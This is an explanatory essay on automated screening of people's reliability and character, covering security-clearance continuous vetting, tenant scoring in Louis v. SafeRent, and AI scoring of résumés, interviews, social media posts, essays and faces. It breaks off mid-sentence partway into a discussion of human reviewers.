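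The next step is to automate preliminary determinations, in which an agency decides from a few early checks whether someone can start work while the full investigation continues. Knouff expected DCSA to offer this during fiscal 2026, and the Performance Accountability Council scheduled it for August. Software that clears people at this stage has less evidence. The full investigation can still find what the software missed, but by then the person may have spent weeks or months in the job.

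### Continuous vetting

Continuous vetting has now almost completely replaced periodic reinvestigations. DCSA ended reinvestigations for contractors in May 2026 and, with a few exceptions, stopped offering them to other agencies at the end of June. Continuous vetting uses automated checks that produce an alert when they find something.

Under the old system, someone had to decide every five or ten years whether a person could keep a clearance. Now a person who triggers no alerts can keep it without such a decision, much as if the clearance renewed automatically every day.

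Automated checks are clearly better than periodic reinvestigation at catching conduct that leaves a record. If someone who is reinvestigated every five years were arrested at a random point in that cycle and told no one, the arrest would go unnoticed for two and a half years on average. An automated check can find it soon after it enters the database.

A reinvestigation could find things that never enter a database. Youpa and colleagues list personal interviews, references, residences and former spouses among what a federal investigation can include. A former wife might describe heavy drinking, or a colleague might mention an unexplained new car or a friend at a foreign embassy. Record checks would pick up the drinking only if it led to something like an arrest or unpaid bills. The five-yearly questionnaire can ask about such things, but the person answering has an obvious reason to leave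 them out.

The loss is probably greatest for Top Secret holders, whose reinvestigations usually involved interviews. Less has changed at the Secret level. Youpa and colleagues found that software could already clear 69 percent of the reinvestigations that had a no-issues code.

Somebody has to look into each alert before anything is decided. Czyz (2026), a director at Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that alerts in need of review had risen from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025. Some alerts need further investigation, and the backlog of these rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026). Automating the search has therefore created a lot of new work for people,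 and the government doesn't act on the warnings until that work is done.

It is hard to tell how well agencies are carrying out continuous vetting. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison 2026) reports that defense contractors have complained about how DCSA handles alerts and have asked it for figures. Figures may not help much at first, because when GAO examined the data that seven agencies had reported for oversight in one quarter of fiscal 2024, it rated 86 percent of the continuous vetting data inaccurate or incomplete. GAO planned to publish two reviews of continuous vetting in fall 2026.

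A fair comparison requires the number of reinvestigations that uncovered something serious that no record check would have found. If very few did, ending reinvestigations was sensible, because they were slow and expensive. None of the government's progress reports or testimony discussed here includes that number.

### From fixed rules to small judgments

Baweja and colleagues concluded that they were running out of rules they could safely loosen. To clear many more people, the software would have to interpret more of the file. They suggested that it assess the number, size and age of an applicant's debts, and use language processing to identify trivial discrepancies about past jobs, such as a wrong title or date. In a 2019 study in the same series, published by the Pentagon's Office of People Analytics, researchers had already tried language processing on the text of investigation files and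 reported preliminary success in reproducing some of the existing rules.

This would require the software to judge whether a discrepancy is trivial, which adjudicators do now. Checking whether a result code is on a list takes no such judgment, because there is one right answer and anyone with the list can verify it. If the software wrongly decides that a discrepancy doesn't matter, the file looks clean and no adjudicator sees it.

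DCSA's plans for AI go in the same direction, but the AI would not clear anyone by itself. It would pass the "little tiny decisions" that Mark Nehmer described in June 2026 to an analyst. Nehmer was speaking about companies as well as individuals. Defense One reported his estimate that a recent overhaul of defense purchasing would leave the agency with some 43,000 clearance requests a year. DCSA has published firmer plans for the companies. It wants AI to help check their security arrangements and any foreign ownership, and it intends to have the system fully running by the end of fiscal 2027.

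The effect of changing a fixed rule can be measured exactly, an advantage that will be hard to keep with a model that reads text. Baweja and colleagues could change a single rule, rerun the same files and count how many applicants passed as a result. The work was still slow, because the system was built for daily use and testing required special software and secure file transfers. A model can also be run on old files, including those of people whom adjudicators refused, but its small decisions may change with every update, so DCSA would have to repeat the test each time.

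## Scores that predict reliability

Lenders began using statistical formulas to judge applicants' reliability in the late 1950s, long before the Pentagon wrote its rules for clean files. Until then, they had relied on investigators who found out what others thought of an applicant.

### From neighbors' opinions to credit files

Lewis Tappan started the first successful credit-reporting business after the financial panic of 1837, according to *Creditworthy*, Publishers Weekly's review of media scholar Josh Lauer's history of the industry. Local correspondents reported on business owners' character for lenders who had never met them. In BackStory's *Segment from Keeping Tabs*, a historian reads several reports on Robert Brown. One correspondent wrote, "Character very good, capacity moderate." In the last report, from 1880, a correspondent advised caution and noted that Brown had no means.

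Credit reporting later spread to ordinary consumers. *The good consumer* (Lauer, 2008) argues that financial identity is a form of moral identity, and that the good consumer was expected to be an upright citizen as well as a prompt payer. The Retail Credit Company, founded in Atlanta in 1899, investigated people nationwide, mostly for insurers and employers. Its inspectors asked neighbors how much an applicant drank, how they kept house and whether there was anything wrong with their morals.

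A neighbor might know that a man had fallen into debt while supporting a sick parent. She might also dislike his politics or his race and repeat a rumor about him, and he usually wouldn't find out what she said.

In 1966 a congressional committee investigating a proposed federal database learned, partly by accident, that private credit bureaus already had databases on the American public, as Lauer recounts in *Database Panic*. The government dropped its own plan. Complaints about secret files and malicious gossip then helped produce the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Under the act, anyone who orders a report that uses interviews with neighbors must tell the applicant. The reporting company must also recheck damaging interview material more than three months old before using it again.

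James Millstone, a newspaper editor, sued under the act after he moved to St. Louis and nearly lost his car insurance. O'Hanlon Reports had sent someone to his old street in Washington, and its file described him as a "hippy type" whom neighbors suspected of using drugs. Most of this came from one neighbor. In 1976 an appeals court upheld an award of damages against the company.

By then statistical scoring was spreading. Fair, Isaac and Company, founded by an engineer and a mathematician, sold its first scoring system in 1958 and introduced the general-purpose credit score now known as FICO in 1989. Retail Credit, which renamed itself Equifax in 1975, is now one of the three big credit bureaus that supply the data for such scores. Lenders no longer needed a neighbor's opinion of an applicant, so they stopped hearing rumors about drug use, but also explanations such as a sick parent.

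### How a score is built

To build a score for rental applicants, a company needs two things for each of its past tenants: the information in the tenant's file at the time of application, and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the tenant fell a month behind on rent within a year. Software then chooses how much weight to give each piece of information so that the scores best fit the outcomes. The company should test the resulting formula on past tenants it left out, because a formula can fit the cases used to build it and still predict new ones badly.

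One common method, logistic regression, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability:

*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Each *x* is an input, each *b* is a weight, and *p* is the estimated chance that the applicant will fall behind. The second line keeps *p* between 0 and 1 for any value of *z*.

Suppose a company uses three inputs and arrives at this formula:

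*z* = −2 + 0.5 × (debts in collection) + 1 × (eviction filings) − 0.1 × (years of credit history)

It then converts *z* into a score of 400 − 50*z*, so higher scores are better. Ana and Ben apply to a landlord who sets the threshold at 500, which corresponds to a 12 percent chance of falling behind.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Debts in collection | 3 | 0 |
| Eviction filings | 0 | 0 |
| Years of credit history | 5 | 10 |
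| *z* | −1 | −3 |
| Estimated chance of falling behind | 27% | 5% |
| Score | 450 | 550 |
| Result | Refusal | Acceptance |

Now suppose Ana has paid her rent on time for sixteen years, while Ben was often late at his last apartment but his landlord never took him to court. The results stay the same because the formula has no term for rent paid on time. Ana would score 450 no matter how many years she had paid on time.

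The 27 percent could still be accurate as an average. Suppose 100 past tenants had the same three values as Ana, and 27 of them fell behind. Perhaps 40 had long records of paying rent on time, and only 4 of those 40 fell behind. Ana's risk would then be closer to 10 percent, which is within the landlord's limit, and the other 60 would account for most of the missed rent. A leasing manager who read her references could tell which group she belonged to. To make the same distinction, the company would have to add rent history as a fourth input and find the data for it.

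The past cases are also incomplete, because a landlord learns how accepted tenants pay but never how refused applicants would have paid. If the formula scores people like Ana too low, landlords will keep refusing them, and there will be few new cases to use in correcting the formula.

The threshold is a separate choice that should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. If a tenant who pays brings the landlord a gain of *G* and one who falls behind causes a loss of *L*, accepting an applicant is worthwhile on average when *p*, the probability of falling behind, is below *G* / (*G* + *L*). A limit of 12 percent makes sense if the loss is about 7.3 times the gain.

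### Louis v. SafeRent

In 2021 Mary Louis applied for an apartment at Granada Highlands in Malden, Massachusetts. She had a federal housing voucher that paid about 69 percent of her rent. The property's manager, Metropolitan Management Group, screened applicants with a score from SafeRent Solutions. SafeRent was also the company behind CrimSAFE, the product that had flagged Mikhail Arroyo's dismissed charge.

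On May 27 Metropolitan emailed Louis that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy because her score was too low. Bedayn (2024) reports in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* that she had already given notice to her old landlord and was looking after her granddaughter. She offered references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for sixteen years. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights adds that she had a cosigner with a high credit score.

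Metropolitan replied, "we do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening." It invited Louis to apply again when she felt the outcome would be different. She ended up in a less desirable area, in an apartment that cost $200 more a month.

She and another Black voucher holder, Monica Douglas, sued in May 2022, together with a nonprofit that helps people find housing. Their *Amended Complaint* (2022) describes a score between 200 and 800 whose inputs include credit bureau data and scores, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment performance and eviction history. SafeRent did not disclose the weights, and landlords could not change them. A landlord chose a minimum score in consultation with SafeRent and could also set a range below it in which applicants qualified only if they met conditions, commonly paying a larger deposit.

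Landlords therefore chose a threshold without knowing how SafeRent calculated the score. The plaintiffs also alleged that SafeRent sent landlords the score and a recommendation to accept or decline, but not the detailed credit and eviction records behind them. One property manager told a legal aid lawyer that this kept the process fair and protected applicants' privacy. "We really don't need to know anything else," he wrote. Landlords often rely on the score even when they have the records.

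The plaintiffs' central complaint was that the score ignored vouchers. In Massachusetts, public housing authorities paid an average of at least 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord, and increased their share if the tenant's income fell. This makes missed payments less likely, because the tenant's share stays affordable, and the landlord loses less if the tenant does miss one.

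The second effect matters even if the score predicts missed payments perfectly. Suppose Ana has a voucher like Louis's, and the landlord's whole loss from a bad tenancy is unpaid rent. The voucher cuts that loss by 69 percent, from 7.4 times the gain to about 2.3 times. This raises the highest risk worth accepting from 12 percent to about 30 percent. Ana's risk of 27 percent is now acceptable, although her score hasn't changed. The effect would be smaller in practice because a voucher doesn't cover legal fees or an empty apartment, but a landlord who used the same threshold for everyone would miss it.

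Douglas got an apartment on appeal after another management company, Corcoran, refused her in July 2021, citing her credit and an eviction record. She wrote that her landlord had evicted her because he or she wanted the apartment for a family member, and that she had over 26 years of good history with a previous landlord. Her first appeal failed, but Corcoran accepted her after a local housing group helped her write a second. In the meantime, she had stayed until November in a building where a shooting had taken place. According to the plaintiffs, she has paid her rent on time since Corcoran accepted her.

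The plaintiffs relied on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. They did not accuse SafeRent of intending to discriminate. They pointed to median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers in October 2021. These were ordinary credit scores, and the plaintiffs had no comparable figures for SafeRent's own scores.

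SafeRent Solutions (2022) raised this gap when it asked the court to dismiss the case. It also argued that landlords made the housing decisions, that vouchers left tenants responsible for part of the rent, and that federal housing officials explicitly permitted landlords to check voucher holders' credit. The last two points are true and justify looking at how a voucher holder pays bills, but they don't justify leaving the voucher out of the calculation.

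Judge Angel Kelley's July 2023 *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* let the housing discrimination claims proceed and dismissed the claims under the state's consumer protection law. She held that the Fair Housing Act could apply to SafeRent because, on the facts alleged, its score effectively determined who could rent. The EU's top court took a similar view of credit scores that year, under data protection law. Kelley had to assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, so her ruling does not establish that the scores discriminated.

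This was a private class action, though some web pages call it a government suit. The federal government filed only a statement of interest, which supported applying the Fair Housing Act to screening companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*.

SafeRent settled in March 2024 for up to $2.275 million. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, up to $1.175 million was for voucher holders in Massachusetts whom landlords had refused because of their scores, and $1.1 million was for lawyers' fees and costs. The court also approved $10,000 awards for Louis and Douglas.

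The settlement changed SafeRent's product for at least five years. Under the terms in the *Motion to Certify the Classes for Settlement Purposes* (2024), SafeRent can supply a score, or a recommendation that relies on one, only if the landlord certifies that the applicant has no publicly funded voucher. The exception is a score that the National Fair Housing Alliance or another agreed organization has validated for voucher holders. SafeRent must also train landlords in the differences between its scoring models.

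The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) states that the settlement is no admission of wrongdoing. SafeRent told Bedayn that it still believed its scores complied with the law, and that litigation was expensive. The case never went to trial, so no court decided how well the scores predicted rent payments by voucher holders. Independent validation could answer that question if SafeRent seeks it.

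The settlement does much less for applicants without vouchers. SafeRent can still send a landlord a low score for someone with weak credit and no voucher, even if that person has sixteen years of rent receipts.

### Missed payments and character

Most credit scores estimate the chance that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. SafeRent's score was supposed to measure what the company called lease performance, which is broader. SafeRent claimed in its marketing that people with high scores pay on time, take care of the property and stay longer. But much of the information behind the score came from credit files, which mostly describe loans and rarely contain a full history of rent payments.

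People often put rent first when money is short. The plaintiffs cited a 2019 Federal Reserve survey in which 45 percent of people who expected to leave a bill unpaid said they would skip a credit card payment, and 23 percent said they would skip rent or a mortgage payment. Someone with three overdue store cards might therefore have a spotless record with landlords, and Louis says she did.

In 2023, the National Consumer Law Center reported no empirical evidence that credit reports and scores accurately predict a successful tenancy, according to *The Discriminatory Impacts of AI-Powered Tenant Screening Programs* (Karpinski, 2025). Unpaid bills probably help predict at least a little about whether a tenant will pay rent, and a screening company may have private data that shows a connection. But a company that charges landlords for predictions should be able to publish how often they are correct.

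Even a score that predicted missed rent well would measure only a small part of character. People miss payments because they are careless or dishonest, but also because they get sick or lose their jobs. A security clearance applicant with hospital debt could have the same score as a gambler who owes the same amount, and an embezzler who pays every bill on time could score higher than both.

The correspondent who reported on Robert Brown separately judged his character very good and his capacity only moderate, and a lender could read both judgments before deciding. A single score combines them. This may not matter much to a landlord who only wants to know whether the rent will arrive. It matters more when an employer uses the same credit history to decide whether someone is honest enough to handle cash.

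### The case for scores

A score's greatest advantage over the old inspectors is consistency. Two applicants with the same inputs get the same number, whatever a neighbor thinks of their hair. A landlord who applies one threshold to everyone has fewer excuses for refusing Black applicants or single mothers. When Metropolitan refused to make an exception for Louis, it was following a rule that, at another company, might stop a manager from making exceptions only for people he likes.

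Software can also produce a score in seconds from existing records, while an inspector had to travel to the applicant's street and might find nobody home. Lower costs make it practical to consider more applicants, and a quick answer helps someone who has to move by the end of the month.

Scores can also help people whom personal judgment excluded. A banker who lent mainly to men he knew had little reason to trust a divorced woman who had just moved to town, but a good credit file could show him that she repaid her debts. In 1974 Congress banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and it soon added race and religion. A lender can remove such facts from a formula, and an auditor can check the results for each group. A loan officer's impression of a stranger is much harder to audit. A 2007 Federal Reserve study for Congress concluded that credit scoring had probably made credit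 more widely available.

An auditor can check a score for bias only with access to the formula or its results. SafeRent kept its weights secret, so landlords and applicants could not check whether its score was fairer than a manager's judgment. Removing race from the inputs also doesn't remove the effects of past discrimination. If discrimination left a family with less wealth, they have less to fall back on when a wage stops, so they are more likely to miss payments, which lowers their scores. People with little or no credit history may be reliable but lack a record of repaying loans that would show it.

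Louis and Douglas's lawyers suggested a compromise in which SafeRent would count debts unrelated to renting only for applicants who had no landlord references. A newcomer with good credit could still get an apartment without knowing anyone, and sixteen years of paying rent would count in Louis's favor. But the compromise would bring back some of the old problems. A landlord might write a glowing reference to get rid of a bad tenant, or a poor one out of spite, and someone would have to call to check whether the reference was honest.

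## AI that reads résumés, interviews, posts and faces for character

A scoring formula needs numbers, such as a count of unpaid debts. For a long time, a person had to turn a landlord's letter or a recorded interview into numbers before a formula could use it. Software now does this with résumés, interviews, social media posts, essays and photographs.

### How software turns words into a score

In the older of the two common methods, people read a few thousand examples and label them, for instance marking whether each essay shows leadership. A program called a classifier then adjusts itself to match the labels as closely as possible. For each new essay, it estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would have marked "leadership". The vendor picks a threshold above which the program reports the trait. The classifier reproduces the judgments of the people who labeled the examples,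 including their mistakes.

The newer method uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The vendor writes a prompt that contains the criteria, the applicant's text and an instruction to return a score, usually with a short explanation. Nobody has to label examples first. The model generates both the score and the explanation piece by piece, usually with some randomness. The same text can therefore get a different score on the next attempt, and the explanation can be plausible without describing how the model arrived at the score.

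Talenteria (2026), which sells recruitment software, told the campaign group Privacy International that it used to score applicants with OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models. The default criteria were broad, such as work experience, skills and education, and employers could change them. The company said it now uses the GPT-5 family and first extracts more specific criteria, such as a particular certification, from the job description.

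### What makes a score valid

A score is valid if it measures the trait it is named after. A conscientiousness score, for example, is valid only to the extent that people who score higher really are more conscientious.

The score first has to be reliable, meaning that it stays about the same when nothing about the applicant has changed. Suppose a company scores the same group of people twice, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of *R* (1 would mean perfect agreement, 0 no relationship). Under the standard assumption that the errors are random, the score's correlation with any trait or later outcome can't exceed √*R*. If *R* is 0.5, the ceiling is about 0.71. A reliable score can still be invalid. For example, a program that scored people's honesty by counting the letters in their surnames would give the same scores every time, but it wouldn't be measuring honesty.

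Researchers can also check whether a score predicts outcomes such as graduating or being fired. This is useful evidence, but a score can predict an outcome without measuring the trait it is named for. For example, a "perseverance" score might mostly reflect how polished an essay is. If students from rich families write more polished essays and also graduate more often because they can afford to stay in college, the score would predict graduation but barely measure perseverance. That might not matter to a college that only wants to know who will graduate, but it should matter a great deal to an adjudicator who has to decide whether a particular person is honest.

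### Résumés

Employers who spoke to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tended to use automated tools before applicants had any direct contact with a person, according to the ICO's *How are employers automating their recruitment processes*. An unreliable score at that stage can end an application before anyone has read it.

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* describes a test of two platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, in January and February 2026. Two staff members acted as applicants, one for a legal job and one for a technical job. They posted ten identical listings for each job and applied once to each listing with the same résumé. They then sent ten copies of the résumé to a single listing. Finally, they repeated the first step with résumés that ChatGPT wrote from the job advertisement and a list of their previous jobs.

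Identical material got different scores on both platforms:

| Material | Scores |
|---|---|
| Manatal, ChatGPT résumé, technical job | 55% and 78% |
| Talenteria, ChatGPT résumé, technical job | 4.4 and 4.57 out of 10 |
| Talenteria, ChatGPT résumé, legal job | up to 0.44 points apart |
| Talenteria, legal job, in a later test with a threshold | from below 6 to at least 7 |
| Talenteria, AI video interview, legal job | 4.9 to 6.0 |

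Some of these differences are trivial, but even a small one matters if it crosses a threshold. For the later test, the group told Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the legal applications should therefore have gone to the reject folder, and others should have gone on to an interview. The software left both low scorers uncategorized, along with an application that had scored 7. It also rejected only two of the technical applications, although all of them had scored below 6 and others had the same 2.83 as those two.

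The ChatGPT résumés left out the names of universities and employers but still scored higher than the ones the staff members had written. One even had a placeholder where the degree should have been. On Talenteria, the best ChatGPT résumé beat the worst human one by 3.67 points out of 10. These are the two extremes, so the typical gap must be smaller. Talenteria replied that it doesn't favor AI writing as such, but that a résumé tailored to the job description may contain more matching terms. That explanation is probably right, and it means applicants can raise their scores by copying terms from the job description.

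Two of the group's other complaints are weaker. When it added a requirement for any one of six languages to a Manatal listing, the applicant's score rose from 60 to 70 percent, although the résumé mentioned no language qualifications. But one of the six was English, and a résumé written in English is decent evidence that the applicant knows English. The group also objected when Talenteria gave one star out of four to a programmer who knew C++, Python, JavaScript and Rust but not Java or C#. A technical recruiter would probably have been more generous, but the expected answer included Java and C#, and this was a "knockout" question, which Talenteria says is meant for strict requirements. The group notes that the setup page for its free trial didn't explain this.

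Talenteria also pointed out that two qualified recruiters may weigh the same résumé differently. Software has an advantage because an employer can cheaply run a résumé through it ten times and average the results. If the errors are independent, averaging cuts the typical random error by about two-thirds. It would not remove the reward for copying the advertisement, which affects every run in the same direction.

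The test used two people's résumés and free trials of two products, one of which labeled its AI features as beta. Talenteria says it has since changed its models and scoring, and now lets recruiters override a score. The test measured the reliability of job-fit scores, so it shows little about character. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) studied something closer to character when they audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two products whose makers claim they can infer personality from résumés or online profiles. Crystal often gave the same résumé different personality scores depending on whether it was submitted as a PDF or plain text.

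### The word "officer"

In the fall of 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was rushing to hire 10,000 officers by the end of the year. Recruits with law enforcement experience took four weeks of training online. Everyone else was supposed to attend an eight-week course at a federal academy in Georgia.

ICE used an AI tool to sort recruits' résumés. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, relaying an NBC News report, says the tool put anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" in the experienced group, including people who had only written that they hoped to become ICE officers. Police1's *AI screening error led to ICE hires being deployed while undertrained* gives the example of a "compliance officer", who typically checks that a company follows regulations.

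The tool classified most of the new applicants as experienced officers, so anyone who had looked at the totals might have suspected an error. ICE found the error more than a month into the hiring drive, then had staff review the résumés by hand and recalled recruits to the academy. The officials who described the error did not know how many people had received the wrong training or how many of those had started making arrests. They said field offices give recruits further training before sending them out, and that the affected recruits had probably received it.

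This account rests on two officials who spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to discuss the matter. *ICE's AI Tool Has Been a Complete Disaster* (Wilkins) calls the tool a large language model, but *Incident 1343* (AI Incident Database, 2026) lists the technology and its developers as unknown. A simple keyword search would make this mistake, while a current language model would usually distinguish a compliance officer from a police officer.

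Homeland Security's internal watchdog later concluded that the department had hired and trained deportation officers too quickly, according to AP's *Trump's ICE hiring surge came with cuts to officer training, watchdog finds* (2026). Newhouse's *ICE recruit retook test 32 times before passing under loosened training rules* (2026) reports that one recruit retook a test 32 times before passing. These findings fit the officials' description of a rushed hiring drive, but they concern training, not the sorting of résumés.

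It is much easier to establish whether someone has worked as a police officer than whether they are honest. The first question has a factual answer, which a vetting officer could get by reading the job title or calling the former employer. ICE's error was also a kind of missed detection, so some of the risk fell on the people these recruits might arrest.

### Interviews

The US government has been testing AI interviews on applicants to Tech Force, a program that brings technology workers into federal agencies for two years. According to unnamed officials cited in CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* (September 2026), AI agents on a platform called CodeSignal would ask each applicant standardized questions, then record and summarize the answers for hiring managers to evaluate. The pilot came shortly after a memo that, according to FedScoop's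 *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), treats many uses of AI in evaluating applicants as needing no extra risk controls. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that Tech Force had about 500 engineers at work by November, half its original goal.

In the process CBS News describes, the AI gathers evidence and a manager judges it. Jabarian and Henkel used a similar division of labor in their 2025 field experiment on AI interviewers. Asking everyone the same questions makes applicants easier to compare. But a manager with fifty recordings may read only the AI's summaries, so the AI influences the judgment if it leaves out, for example, an applicant's explanation for a gap in employment.

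Talenteria's video interview software also scores the answers. Privacy International's two applicants repeated scripted answers to the main questions over 16 sessions, and the sessions for the legal job scored between 4.9 and 6.0. The sessions differed slightly because the software made up different follow-up questions each time. The applicants always replied that they would have to get back to it on that, which may have been a worse response to some questions than to others. The software also malfunctioned in several sessions, repeating a question or waiting in silence until the applicant prompted it.

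Other companies have claimed that their software can read personality from video. In 2021, reporters at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested a product from Retorio, a Munich company, by having an actress give the same answers while varying her appearance. Her personality scores changed when she wore glasses or a headscarf. A bookshelf in the background also changed an applicant's scores. Human interviewers may well be influenced by the same things, but employers buy personality tests to avoid that.

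HireVue, a large seller of video interview software, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analyzing applicants' faces. It said the visual data added little to its analysis of their words.

### Social media posts

*Employers Are Using AI To Screen Job Seekers' Online Presence* (Michelle, 2026) reports that more employers are adopting technology that analyzes applicants' public online activity before making an offer. One vendor, Ferretly, sorts public posts and images into categories such as threats, prejudice and drug references, and reports the ones it flags. The employer can then read the post itself, which is an important protection because "I'm going to kill my brother" could be a threat or, under a photograph of an empty refrigerator, a joke. The company must also make sure that the account belongs to the applicant, which is harder when the name is common, as it is with court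 records.

In 2018 Predictim, a California startup, offered parents a service that scanned a babysitter's posts on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram and rated the sitter from 1 to 5 for risks such as drug abuse, bullying and a disrespectful attitude. The *Washington Post* described a sitter who scored 2 for bullying and for disrespect. The service didn't explain which posts had counted against her, so her employer could not tell whether it had found cruelty or a joke. After the report, Facebook restricted Predictim's access to its data and Twitter blocked it entirely. Predictim suspended the service within weeks.

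To show that its rating was valid, Predictim would have needed evidence that sitters with worse scores treated children worse. Serious mistreatment by babysitters is rare, so such evidence would be hard to collect, and most bad scores would have been false alarms even if the software had been fairly accurate.

The labels used to train such software can be wrong too. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labeled tweets were up to twice as likely to call tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. In an experiment, labelers were less likely to mark a tweet as offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English. Software trained on the original labels would repeat the labelers' misunderstanding of the dialect in its reports.

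In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department was beginning AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. The department was looking for people who appeared to support Hamas or other US-designated terrorist groups, and it could revoke their visas. In June, it told student visa applicants to make their accounts public so that consular officers could check them.

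"Appears to support Hamas" is a hard category for any reader to apply. A student who shares a clip of a Hamas speech may be endorsing it, criticizing it or passing on the news. Many people disagree about where opposition to Israel's conduct of a war becomes support for its enemy, so whoever writes the prompt or labels the examples has to settle a political dispute. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how often the software misreads people.

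Courts have so far said more about the government's motives than about its software. In September 2025, after a trial in Boston, federal judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. Much of the evidence concerned names that officials had taken from Canary Mission, a website that profiles critics of Israel, and people, not software, had written the reports on them. The ruling suggests that even accurate AI reviews could be unlawful, because software that identified pro-Palestinian students perfectly would only have made the unlawful targeting more efficient. It doesn't establish whether such reviews are accurate. In October, three labor unions sued separately over the monitoring itself, alleging that the government uses AI to search for views it dislikes.

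### Essays

The most careful attempt to find character in writing predates chatbots. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) studied short essays about activities and jobs from US college applications made in 2008 and 2009. Research assistants and admissions officers read 3,131 of them and marked whether each showed any of seven qualities, including leadership, perseverance and a wish to help others. The researchers then trained a language model to reproduce these marks, and it succeeded across demographic groups.

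They next scored the essays of 309,594 applicants and checked who had graduated from college within six years. Adding all seven scores to the applicants' test scores and backgrounds modestly improved the prediction of who graduated.

This is evidence from a very large sample that the model's scores can predict, but it is weaker evidence that they measure character. The model learned what readers thought an essay showed, and those readers had never met the applicants or seen them persevere at anything. A student who invented two years of volunteering would get the same score as one who had done it, whereas an admissions officer who suspected the lie could call the school.

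Lira and colleagues recommended using such scores to assist admissions officers, not replace them. They also warned that applicants have a reason to game any measure that affects who gets in. In 2009, gaming an essay took effort or a paid tutor. Now an applicant can ask a chatbot for 150 words that show perseverance, and Privacy International's placeholder-filled résumés suggest that software may score the result favorably.

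### Faces

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) used software to estimate the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 people with MBAs. The researchers found that these "Photo Big Five" scores predicted the rank of a person's business school, their pay and their later promotions. For career outcomes, the scores added about as much predictive power as grades and standardized test scores did.

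The estimates came from a method that Kachur, Osin and colleagues published in 2020. They collected 31,367 photographs from 12,447 volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire, and trained neural networks to predict the questionnaire results from the photographs. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.243 with the volunteers' own answers, so they accounted for about 6 percent of the variation. The correlation was highest for conscientiousness, at 0.36 for men and 0.335 for women.

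Suppose a company keeps the half of its applicants whose faces lead to the highest predictions of conscientiousness. If both the predictions and the true scores follow a bell curve, the share of those kept who belong in the more conscientious half is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation between predictions and true scores. With *r* at 0.36, that is about 62 percent, compared with 50 percent if the company drew lots. The company would also turn away 38 percent of its more conscientious applicants.

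The link between the scores and pay is hard to interpret because employers see faces too. If they favor people who look confident or prosperous, a program that detects this look will predict pay even if it detects nothing about how anyone behaves. Researchers can adjust for attractiveness and race, but probably not for everything that an interviewer reacts to. A photograph also shows whether someone could afford a good suit and a professional photographer. The study therefore shows that the scores predict pay, but only their modest correlations with the questionnaire connect them with personality. Guenzel and colleagues warned that using the scores to screen applicants raises concerns about individual autonomy and statistical discrimination, which means judging people by the average of a group they resemble. Applicants also have much less control over the shape of their face than over a debt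 they can pay off or an old arrest they can explain.

Even a perfectly accurate Photo Big Five would leave out much of what a vetting officer wants to know. Honesty, for example, is not one of the five traits, and some psychologists measure it as part of a sixth.

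## What the remaining human reviewer does

Most automated screening leaves a person near the end of the process, such as a manager who receives the AI's summary of an interview, a leasing agent who receives a score, or an adjudicator who receives the files that failed an automatic check. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review.

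To change anything, these people need time to read the case, access to the evidence behind the software's output, and the authority to overrule it. The staff who told Mary Louis that they couldn't override her SafeRent score lacked the authority. Some landlords lack the evidence because the screening company gives them only a score or recommendation, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials*. Reviewers will probably overrule the software less often if doing so means extra paperwork or a conversation with a supervisor. They also can't correct mistakes in cases that the software never sends them.

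Reviewers who have the time, evidence and authority to overrule the software may still defer to it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence.

### Landlords reading screening reports

For *Which Information Matters?* (2022), Wonyoung So recruited 209 people who said they were landlords through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read 25 simulated screening reports and chose whether to accept the applicant, accept with a security deposit of up to three months' rent, or refuse. Together they made 5,225 decisions.

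Five of the 25 reports were clean. Ten had a less serious record, such as a misdemeanor, an arrest with no recorded outcome, or an eviction case that a judge had dismissed. The other ten had a felony conviction, a sex offense or an eviction order. In every report, So gave the applicant a "fair" credit score and removed the name.

One group of landlords saw only that a record existed. Another saw the full details. A third saw a risk score of low, mid or high, and had to click a link to read the details. So's regression results imply roughly these acceptance rates:

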